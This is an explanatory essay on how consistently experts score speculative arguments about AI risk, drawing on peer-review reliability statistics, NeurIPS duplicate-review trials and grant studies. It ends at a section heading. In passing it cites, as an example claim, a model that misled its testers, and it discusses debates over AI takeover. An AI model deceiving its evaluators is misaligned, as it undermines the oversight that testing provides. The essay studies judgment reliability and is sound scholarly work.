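# How reliably experts can judge speculative arguments about AI risk

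## What it means to judge a speculative argument reliably

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence includes experiments and proofs, but much of it is argument about events that have not happened: whether AI systems could take control from humans, how that might happen, and which precautions would help. Journals, funders and prize panels commonly decide which of these analyses are good by asking experts to read and score them. Such judgments are reliable to the extent that independent judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same work the same score.

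Suppose three competent readers score an essay which argues that AI systems will probably take over from humanity within a few decades. Out of 10, Ann gives it 3, Ben 6 and Cara 9. Ann and Cara may both think the conclusion is false, but Ann marked the essay down for that while Cara scored how well it was argued. Cara may give nearly everything an 8 or 9. Ann may care most about evidence and Cara about new ideas, or Ann may have read the essay at the end of a bad day. A funder would want to respond differently in each case, but couldn't tell from the scores alone which one applied.

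### Why nobody can look up the answer

An argument is speculative, as the term is used here, if nobody can currently check its conclusion by experiment, observation or proof. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AI risk with asteroid risk. People have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can estimate the odds of a large one that nobody has ever seen from the relation between an asteroid's size and how often one that big arrives. No theory of that kind exists for AI takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no reference class either, meaning a set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate. Candidates include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but they think neither bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or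 lose control of it.

There are reference classes for AI risk, but no agreed one. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) reviews the candidates and concludes that they give a non-speculative case for concern. But its starting probabilities for human extinction caused by advanced AI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes it includes and how it combines them. A reader judging an essay built on one of these classes therefore still has to judge the argument for choosing it.

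A prize panel can't wait for the outcome, because it has to decide this year and nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast that came true. A good forecasting record may not show whose judgment to trust either, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to these questions. In their thought experiment about rare events, two forecasters both know the true probability of everything, but one never states a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster reliably came out ahead. This problem matters when the dispute is between 1% and one in a million. It matters much less when one reader says 5% and another says 50%, where the difficulties are mainly the wait and the doubt that forecasting skill carries over.

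*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible answer and no widely accepted way of resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments. The lack of an accepted method matters most for judging. Most of philosophy is conceptual in this sense, and many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. In the theory of voting, for example, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is consistent, but whether those axioms capture what anyone means by "fair" is a conceptual question.

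An essay on AI takeover also mixes different kinds of claims. It might report that a model misled its testers, which a reader can check by looking at the experiment. It might then say that the model was pursuing a goal, which depends partly on what it means to have a goal. Finally, it might say that much more capable systems would pursue goals in the same way, and no experiment yet exists to test that. A reader can be an expert on the first claim and no better than anyone else at judging the last. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line within alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He separates the work people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods from the rest, which he calls conceptual. In a comment under the essay, he adds that human evaluation has a better track record in sciences such as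 physics and biology than in philosophy or futurism. The conceptual part of the field is substantial. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that reducing AI risk involves many tasks that rely heavily on argumentation.

### Three questions a score can answer

"How good is this essay?" can mean at least three things: whether its conclusion is true, whether its argument is good, or whether the work is worth funding or reading.

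One response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows that these questions can have different answers. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), has a good deal of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But the book's thesis also requires that everyone would die even if superintelligence arrived decades from now, after long experience with powerful but weaker AI systems. Shlegeris rejects this further claim, and therefore the thesis, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about it. He still recommends the book, and thinks its first two parts are the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. His answers are no to the first question, partly yes to the second and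 yes to the third, and it isn't obvious what single mark out of 10 would express all of them.

Reviewers who think AI is dangerous can still find fault with a book that argues for that view. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the risk of AI takeover as high (he gives a range of 1% to 40%) but found the book's arguments worse than he had expected. He was agnostic about whether its message does good overall. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, judged the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, and thought they had not fully explained their premises.

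A simpler case separates the first two questions completely. Suppose an author claims that a certain safety test is worthless, and a critic points out that the author's main example involves a model that was never given the test. A reader who has other grounds for thinking the test worthless can recognize that this objection is strong and still believe the author's conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that their own raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views of its conclusion. The researchers think arguments are generally easier to rate than conclusions.

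Philosophers have long practised this separation. David Lewis, in *Academic appointments* (1989), noted that when a philosophy department hires, its members argue about a candidate's rigour and originality but never about whether the candidate's doctrines are true, even though they all want to advance knowledge and being right helps. Lewis considered the respectable reasons for ignoring truth. The voters may be mistaken themselves, a dissenter may be a good long shot, and someone wrong on the big question may be right on many smaller ones. He thought these reasons had some weight, but nowhere near enough to explain why departments give truth no weight at all. He explained this as a tacit treaty. Materialists don't vote for materialists as such, because if they did, the dualists would vote for dualists, and neither side can be sure who would win.

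A panel that keeps to the treaty might agree very well on how skilfully two essays on AI risk argue without judging which one is right. That agreement would be of limited help to a funder who must choose between the plans the essays recommend. The treaty may also be harder to keep when the subject is AI risk. Lewis noted that a side has no reason to sign if it expects to triumph soon, and that the bargain holds because there will always be another vote. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in five years may doubt that there will be another vote.

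### Agreeing and being wrong

Validity is the extent to which a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. The obvious way to test it is to compare scores with a better measure of the same quality, but Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that no accepted gold standard exists for grant proposals or journal papers. This problem is even greater for speculative arguments. Researchers so often study agreement because they can measure it without knowing the right answer.

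Agreement among judges is useful, because scores that are mostly chance cannot track anything, but it is not enough. Five judges might read two essays about AI takeover, one a vivid story with named companies and a date for each disaster, the other a dry list of considerations. If all five give the story 8 and the list 5, their reliability on this pair is perfect. But each added detail makes a story less probable as well as more gripping. If the judges scored the story higher because it was gripping, their scores don't show which essay has the better case. Adding judges who respond the same way would only repeat the mistake. An error that pushes judgments in a consistent direction is called bias, and comparing judges who share a bias will not reveal it.

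Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, believe that alignment research involves many tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They worry that human reviewers would miss errors in such research when AI agents do it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that averaging many people's probabilities of an AI catastrophe may not improve accuracy if most of the forecasters share the same biases. They suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up such forecasting. A similar bias among election forecasters would become apparent after a few elections, but there are no comparable results to check forecasts of AI catastrophe against.

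### Where the scatter comes from

Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same work. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein break it into parts in their book *Noise*, which strategy+business reviewed in *How noisy is your company?*. Level noise is the difference between judges who are harsh on average and judges who are lenient, as in sentencing for bank robbery. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to a particular case. Two insurance underwriters may charge the same on average and still price one policy very differently. Among readers of essays, pattern noise would often arise because they weigh qualities differently, with one reader marking down essays that lack data and another marking up essays that say something new. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different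 days.

The amount of noise can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance, and the rest is noise.

A small invented example shows how to measure this. Ann, Ben and Cara now score five essays.

| Essay | Ann | Ben | Cara | Essay's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Export controls on chips | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
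| Moral status of AI systems | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Bargaining between AI systems | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge's average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works:

ICC = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance within essays)

We first find the variance within essays. We square each score's distance from its essay's average and add up the squares. The sum is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 for the takeover essay and 30 for the whole table. Each essay has three scores and so two degrees of freedom, which makes ten in all. Dividing the sum by the degrees of freedom gives a variance within essays of 30/10 = 3.

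The squared distances of the essays' average scores from the overall average, 5, add up to 10, so the variance of the five averages is 10/4 = 2.5. Luck accounts for 3/3 = 1 of this, because each average is taken over three scores with a noise variance of 3. The remaining 1.5 reflects real differences between essays. The ICC is therefore 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or 0.33. The other two thirds of the variation in single scores has to do with who gave the score, when, and how that person responded to that particular essay.

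A common rule of thumb is that reliability below 0.4 is poor. Erosheva and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer's score in a sample of 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The average of three reviewers' scores had an estimated reliability of 0.61, because averaging cancels some of the noise.

Consistent differences in harshness, such as Ann's average of 4 and Cara's of 6, account for 10 of the 30 units of squared distance within essays. A version of the ICC that ignores these differences is 0.40, which is not much better. Adding a point to all of Ann's scores and subtracting one from all of Cara's still leaves the takeover essay with scores of 4 and 8. The remaining disagreement is pattern noise and occasion noise, which cannot be separated using this table. To separate them, the judges would have to score the same essays again after forgetting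 their first scores.

In this model, the correlation between one judge's score and an essay's underlying quality is the square root of the ICC, here 0.58. "Underlying quality" means only the average score that an unlimited number of similar judges would give, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores are valid. If all the judges overrate vivid stories, the average score for those stories will also be too high.

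The ICC also depends on the mix of works. If we drop the best and worst essays from the table, the remaining averages are 4, 5 and 6. These differ less than we would expect from noise alone, so the estimated ICC is zero, even though the judges' scores for the remaining essays are the same. With real proposals, Erosheva and colleagues also found that the estimate fell to zero when they kept only about the top two thirds of applications. So a low ICC among a prize's finalists may mean only that the finalists are about equally good, and anyone comparing two studies of reviewers should first check how varied the submissions were.

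For decisions such as accept or reject, researchers commonly measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose Ann and Ben each read 100 essays and accept 20. They both accept 8 and both reject 68, so they agree on 76. That is only 8 more than if each had picked 20 at random, when they would have agreed on average on 4 acceptances and 64 rejections, or 68 essays.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

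Ann and Ben's agreement is a quarter of the way from what chance would produce to perfect agreement. If Ann accepts an essay, there is only a 40% chance that Ben accepts it too.

### Is disagreement always error?

The discussion so far has treated scatter as a defect, which the philosopher Carole Lee objects to in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). Psychologists who study tests expect an ICC above 0.9 for an intelligence test and about 0.6 for essay marking. The Rorschach inkblot test has an ICC of about 0.2. In the grant programmes Lee lists, the ICC for a single reviewer was between 0.19 and 0.37. Peer review is a bad test by the psychologists' standard, but that standard assumes that every submission has one overall quality, on a single scale, that each reviewer is trying to measure.

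Lee gives two reasons why good reviewers might differ. First, they may be judging different parts of the work. If an editor chooses one reviewer for statistics and another for theory, and the paper has good theory but poor statistics, their scores should be far apart even though they do not contradict each other. The second reason comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Scientists can agree that accuracy matters but disagree about which theory is more accurate, because the definition of accuracy does not settle which phenomena a theory most needs to get right. Similarly, two reviewers can both value novelty but disagree about whether a paper is novel.

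The evidence is consistent with reasonable disagreement among reviewers, but also with carelessness. If reviewers differed only in how they weighted the same qualities, they should agree when scoring each quality separately. But for the Australian Research Council, single-reviewer reliability was only 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. Lee says one would expect such figures if reviewers apply each criterion to different features of the work, but hasty scoring would also produce them. Lee also cites a study of more than 400 reviews of psychology manuscripts, which gives stronger evidence that reviewers attend to different things. Pairs of reviewers rarely made the same critical points or contradicted each other, because they wrote about different aspects of the paper. Yet two tired reviewers who each noticed a few of a paper's many flaws would produce the same pattern. Lee considers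 it an open question how much of the disagreement is reasonable, and thinks the case for reasonable disagreement is clearest when a field has rival camps and no evidence or method that could decide between them. Much of the argument about AI takeover takes place under these conditions.

What reviewers disagree about also matters. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, a study of theoretical physics papers, treats rigour as the least subjective of the three, so the scholarly record may be fairly safe if reviewers disagree only about significance and originality. The same distinction applies to an essay on AI risk. If Ann says that a step in the argument doesn't follow and Cara says that it does, one of them has probably made a mistake or read the step differently. Perhaps neither is mistaken if they disagree about whether the topic deserves money.

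Suppose the prize goes to any essay that scores 7 or more, and each essay gets one reader. The takeover essay wins if Cara reads it and loses if Ann or Ben does, even though all three have respectable reasons for their scores. Lee accepts this and calls it by an older phrase, the "luck of the reviewer draw". In *Disagreements in peer review*, Hill regards varied opinions as a strength and wonders why anyone would invite several reviewers and expect them to agree. But Hill also grants that decisions become partly random if nobody combines the opinions well, and would have reviewers discuss their differences before anyone turns their opinions into numbers and averages them.

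The two sides are partly talking about different things, the reviewer's score and the final decision. A panel that sends every essay to both a statistician and a theorist can have a low ICC and still treat authors equally, provided it would reach the same verdict with another statistician and another theorist. If a panel sends one essay to Ann and the next to Cara, the result depends on which of them an author happens to get, however thoughtful they both are. Lee considered testing agreement between editors, which is closer to the final decision, but found almost no research on it and expected editors to disagree for the same reasons as reviewers. The problem is less serious in some fields. A philosopher whose paper is rejected by one good journal can try several others, and the few leading physics journals accept most of what they receive, but an essay entered for a single prize is judged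 only once.

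## Papers and grant proposals judged twice

An organiser can test how much an essay's result depended on one panel by giving the same entries to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdicts. This doubles the work, and few organisations have tried it. The best-known trials took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For grant proposals and journal papers, researchers have more often compared the scores of individual reviewers. Nearly all these studies cover technical papers or research proposals, which reviewers can partly check against data, proofs and earlier results.

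### Two committees at NeurIPS

In 2014 the conference received 1,678 submissions, and its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of them to two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random. They divided the area chairs, who supervise the reviewing and help make the decisions, partly by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). At least three reviewers scored each copy from 1 to 10, the authors replied to each set of reviews, and the committees decided independently. Reviewers did not know which papers were being reviewed twice, though the area chairs did.

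Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, roughly what people had forecast. The result still surprised many researchers because, as the table shows, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Both figures describe the same 43 papers. The first is lower because it is a share of all submissions, and at a selective conference most submissions are rejected by both committees. The second figure leaves those papers out.

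To interpret either figure we need to know what chance would produce. Suppose each committee accepts a fraction p of the papers by drawing lots. The probability that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the papers. In 2014 the committees accepted 26.2% on average, which gives

2 × 0.262 × 0.738 = 0.387

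Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 38.7% of the papers. The real committees disagreed about two thirds as often, which gives a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The second committee rejected half of the papers that the first accepted, compared with about 74% if it had chosen at random.

The estimate of one half is rough because it rests on fewer than 50 acceptances per committee. In the talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (NIPS is the conference's old name), Lawrence (2015) estimated that between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were repeated.

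A larger trial followed in 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold to 9,122. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report duplicating about 10% of the papers and giving each copy its own area chair and reviewers, without telling them. When the first reviews went out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. The committees disagreed on 203 of these, or 23.0%. Committees choosing at random, with the same average acceptance rate of 22.7%, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew, though researchers had often complained that it had.

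The 23.0% disagreement rate makes the committees look slightly more consistent than they were. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreements. This is defensible because authors are more likely to withdraw a paper with bad reviews, but no committee gave a final verdict on those papers. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of 764 papers and accepted 26.2%, almost exactly as in 2014. The finding that half the accepted papers would change holds either way.

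### What the committees disagreed about

Afterwards the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought. The chairs responded about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

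Some of the real disagreements were about how valuable a contribution was or how much a limitation mattered. In other cases, one committee found a problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it judged them fatally flawed. For two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

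If we count near misses as agreement, the disagreement rate in 2021 falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Random committees would also do better on this looser test, and Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how much better, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Borderline papers can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two committees reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers.

Careless reviewing probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. The organisers asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers. Co-authors who had written the same papers presumably knew them better than any reviewer did, yet they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

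### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

In 2021 the two committees mostly disagreed about which papers were best. They recommended 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight", and only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues also used the area chairs' notes on which decisions could have gone the other way to estimate what a stricter or more lenient conference would have decided.

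| Papers accepted | Average acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same figure for random committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| Without the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| With the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

Under the committees' actual decisions, the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject is 35% lower than if papers were accepted at random. For talks and spotlights, it is only 8% lower. Accepting a third of the papers instead of a quarter would not increase the improvement over chance.

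This can happen even if reviewers judge excellent papers just as accurately as ordinary ones. Suppose both committees' average scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.58, about the level in 2021. If each committee accepts the top half of the papers, the other will also accept about 70% of its choices. This overlap falls to 51%, very close to the real result, if each accepts 22.7%, and to 25% if each accepts 3%. A bell curve gets thin towards the top, so for every paper that belongs in the top 3% there are many slightly weaker ones, and some of those will be lucky with their reviewers. Lawrence similarly points out that a conference that means to reject most papers has many more chances to accept a paper wrongly than to reject one wrongly.

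The 3 shared talks and spotlights are even fewer than this model predicts. But the numbers are small, and the people who chose talks and spotlights also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

A prize that picks 3 winners from 100 essays is equally selective. If two panels agreed as well as the NeurIPS committees did, they would share fewer than one winner on average.

Pairs of grant reviewers show the same pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, under a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs made the same funding decision on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise in the subject agreed no more often.

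### What the scores measured

Cortes and Lawrence later tried to work out where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated the variances of these parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Harshness or leniency therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the total variance, and about half of the rest came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

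The shared half may be an overestimate. If it were right, the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should correlate at

(3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

But in the experiment the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their estimate of 0.50, but 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers, and averages should agree better than that. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies that the shared part of a single reviewer's score is closer to 0.3. Their simulation of three reviewers per paper also suggests that 0.50 is too high. It predicted that just over 60% of accepted papers would be accepted again, which was within the margin of error in 2014 but is well above what the larger 2021 trial found. Reviewers on the same committee may have agreed with each other more than reviewers in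 general do, perhaps because the same area chair had chosen them or because they had read each other's reviews.

As a rough check on validity, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers in the seven years since the conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for those the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

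*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review (2021)* suggests that the correlation between scores and citations vanished among accepted papers because their scores covered only a narrow range. If scores followed a bell curve and predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 in the bottom three quarters of papers would imply one of about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed correlation there was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. So the narrow range explains a good part of the gap, and chance might explain the rest.

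Reviewers' other ratings predicted citations somewhat better. Among accepted papers, a yes-or-no judgment about whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. Citations measure influence, which is a questionable stand-in for quality in machine learning. It would be a worse one for essays on AI risk, because people may often cite an essay that they find alarming or want to refute.

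### New reviewers for old grant proposals

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon had tried something similar with grants decades earlier, in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). Harnad (1985) describes and criticises their study in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. The three researchers took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. New reviewers scored them by mail, with about four reviewers per proposal, as in the original round. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that the new reviewers would have reversed 25% of the decisions, and that a proposal's fate depended about half on luck.

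A quarter of the decisions were reversed, much as at NeurIPS, but agreement was further above chance. Half of these proposals had received funding, so random decisions would have disagreed 50% of the time, and kappa is about 0.5, compared with 0.33 at NeurIPS. The correlations between average scores were only slightly higher than at NeurIPS, so much of the difference in kappa comes from the cutoff being in the middle of the ranking instead of near the top.

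Harnad objected that nobody had made a second decision. Cole, Cole and Simon counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 already implies that about 29% of proposals will change halves, so the count of reversals adds no information. The foundation's officers also relied on the reviewers' written comments, and they normally funded fewer than half the proposals. I think Harnad is right, but his objection is to the word "reversal", and the scores were still only moderately repeatable.

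### When every proposal is strong

The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The 83 individual ratings gave an estimated ICC of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. One of the researchers says in Hamilton's (2018) *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score. Carnes and Pier (2017) report in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that discussion brought the members of a panel closer together, but that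 separate panels still agreed no better than chance.

However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, some after a revision, so they came from roughly the top 18% of submissions. Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper on restricted ranges partly in response to this study, which others had cited as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. In their own data, the ICC also fell to zero when they left out the weaker proposals. Leaving out the stronger ones had less effect, and agreement began to show once the sample included a little less than the bottom half of the proposals. They also showed that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual methods can estimate the ICC as exactly zero when it is actually higher.

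This objection is mostly right, but Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration exaggerates the effect because they picked out the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. A proposal gets into that group partly because its reviewers were generous, and the average scores within the group are artificially close together. Pier and colleagues instead had new reviewers score applications that the NIH had already selected.

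A rough estimate of the ICC in that situation assumes a bell curve and an ICC of 0.34 across all applications, the figure for the NIH sample. If the NIH had identified the truly best 18%, the ICC for new reviewers of those applications would be about 0.10. If it had chosen the top 18% by the average of three reviewers' scores, the ICC would be about 0.21. The first figure is inside Pier and colleagues' confidence interval, and the second is somewhat above it. Their result is therefore compatible with reviewers who can tell strong applications from weak ones fairly well, though it still looks a little low.

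This may not reassure a funder much. It needs little help rejecting the weakest applications, and if it can pay for only one in five, it has to choose among the strong ones, where reviewers' scores are least informative. The zero may therefore describe the choice between finalists fairly well, even though it describes peer review as a whole poorly.

### Larger samples

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and fixed its hypotheses and methods before the analysis. After exclusions, 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications remained. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application instead of the 3 to 5 they had.

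Differences in how harshly reviewers scored again explained little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing each reviewer's tendency to score high or low would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed slightly less than ordinary panel members. Reviewers whom the funder had selected for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. These specialists may see more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may get the most difficult applications. Because reviewers weren't assigned at random, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

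*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), the standard source for journals, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that assumes all the studies share one true reliability and so gives large studies much more weight. The average kappa was 0.17. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, as would happen if small studies were easier to publish when they found high agreement. Bornmann and colleagues called studies with high reliability less credible.

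These figures are for one reviewer's score. The NeurIPS figure is the one implied by the correlation between the two committees' averages.

| Works | Number of works | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts, 48 studies | 19,443 | 0.34 or 0.23 |
| NIH applications, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, full range | 72 | 0.37 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
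| NeurIPS 2014, duplicated papers | 166 | about 0.3 |
| NIH applications, funded only | 25 | 0 |

Apart from the last row, the figures are fairly similar, considering how much the subjects and rating scales differ.

Some researchers have reached more positive conclusions. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, about a European Union research programme, reports very high agreement among expert reviewers, even before they discussed the proposals. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that the usual kappa statistic understates how much reviewers agree. Using an alternative version, it finds substantial agreement about acceptance but not about rejection.

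Much of this conflict is about what to measure. Hesselberg and colleagues mainly measured the average distance, in points on a seven-point scale, between a reviewer's score and the average score for the application. At one funder, the Foundation Dam, this distance was only 0.54 points, the lowest of the four, but the ICC was also the lowest, at 0.18. Dam's reviewers gave most applications similar scores, so their scores were close together but did little to distinguish one application from another. Scores at the Kavli Trust were much more spread out, so the average distance was larger, at 1.00 points, but the ICC was also higher, at 0.26. Close agreement in points can therefore occur because reviewers give nearly every application the same score. The Marie Curie proposals also had generally high scores, and the study of them suggests that this partly explains the agreement between reviewers.

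### Do the humanities agree less?

Essays on AI risk often resemble philosophy more than physics, so it would help to know whether reviewers in the humanities agree less than scientists do. The evidence conflicts. In Norway, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) had found the highest reliability in the humanities among 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund.

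Both results could be true because the studies measured agreement differently. The Austrian study used the ICC, which depends on how much the proposals differ in quality, and the Norwegian study used distance in points, which does not. Humanities reviewers could therefore be further apart on each proposal and still be better at distinguishing between proposals. The Norwegian gap was also small, 0.07 points on the seven-point scale, and mostly reflects how one funder runs its humanities panels. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant effect of discipline on the differences between their journal studies, though they had no separate category for the humanities. These results do not support a confident claim that reviewers of arguments agree much less than reviewers of experiments.

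### From technical papers to AI risk essays

Position papers, in which researchers argue for a view instead of reporting a result, would be a closer comparison. In 2014 NeurIPS asked reviewers to consider whether a submission was a complete piece of work or "merely a position paper". NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, have since opened separate tracks for such papers. Both duplicate-review experiments took place before those tracks opened, so they can't show how often two committees would choose the same position papers.

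The same arithmetic applies to essays. If readers agree imperfectly, whether they are judging proofs or predictions, a panel that picks a few winners from many entries will be more arbitrary than one that picks half. Readers will also agree less about the finalists than about all the entries.

The level of agreement at NeurIPS is harder to apply to essays about AI risk. When one NeurIPS committee found an incorrect proof, the other could check it and concede. A reader who finds the central premise of an essay on AI takeover implausible has no comparable error to point to, and the other readers may have heard the objection before. This is a reason to expect less agreement about essays, but it is easy to overrate. Even at NeurIPS, many disagreements were about how much a contribution or a limitation mattered, and very few chairs changed their minds after reading the other committee's reviews.

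One NeurIPS task did require reviewers to judge possible harm without a clear test. They could flag a paper for ethics review over concerns such as privacy, security or discrimination. In 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict but much less than they did on acceptance. Some of that difference comes from how rare the flags were. The rest may reflect what Beygelzimer and colleagues describe as reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

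There is also one reason to expect more agreement about essays, which is that an open competition may attract entries ranging from excellent to incoherent, and a wide range raises the ICC even if readers are no more careful. An organiser would have to measure agreement in their own competition. The 2021 NeurIPS trial added about 10% to the reviewing, and a conference with thousands of submissions can learn a lot from a tenth of them. In a competition with 100 essays, duplicating ten would show almost nothing. Even if two panels read all 100, the organiser would have fewer duplicates than the 166 that still gave Lawrence a range as wide as 38% to 64%.

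## Experiments on what sways reviewers besides quality

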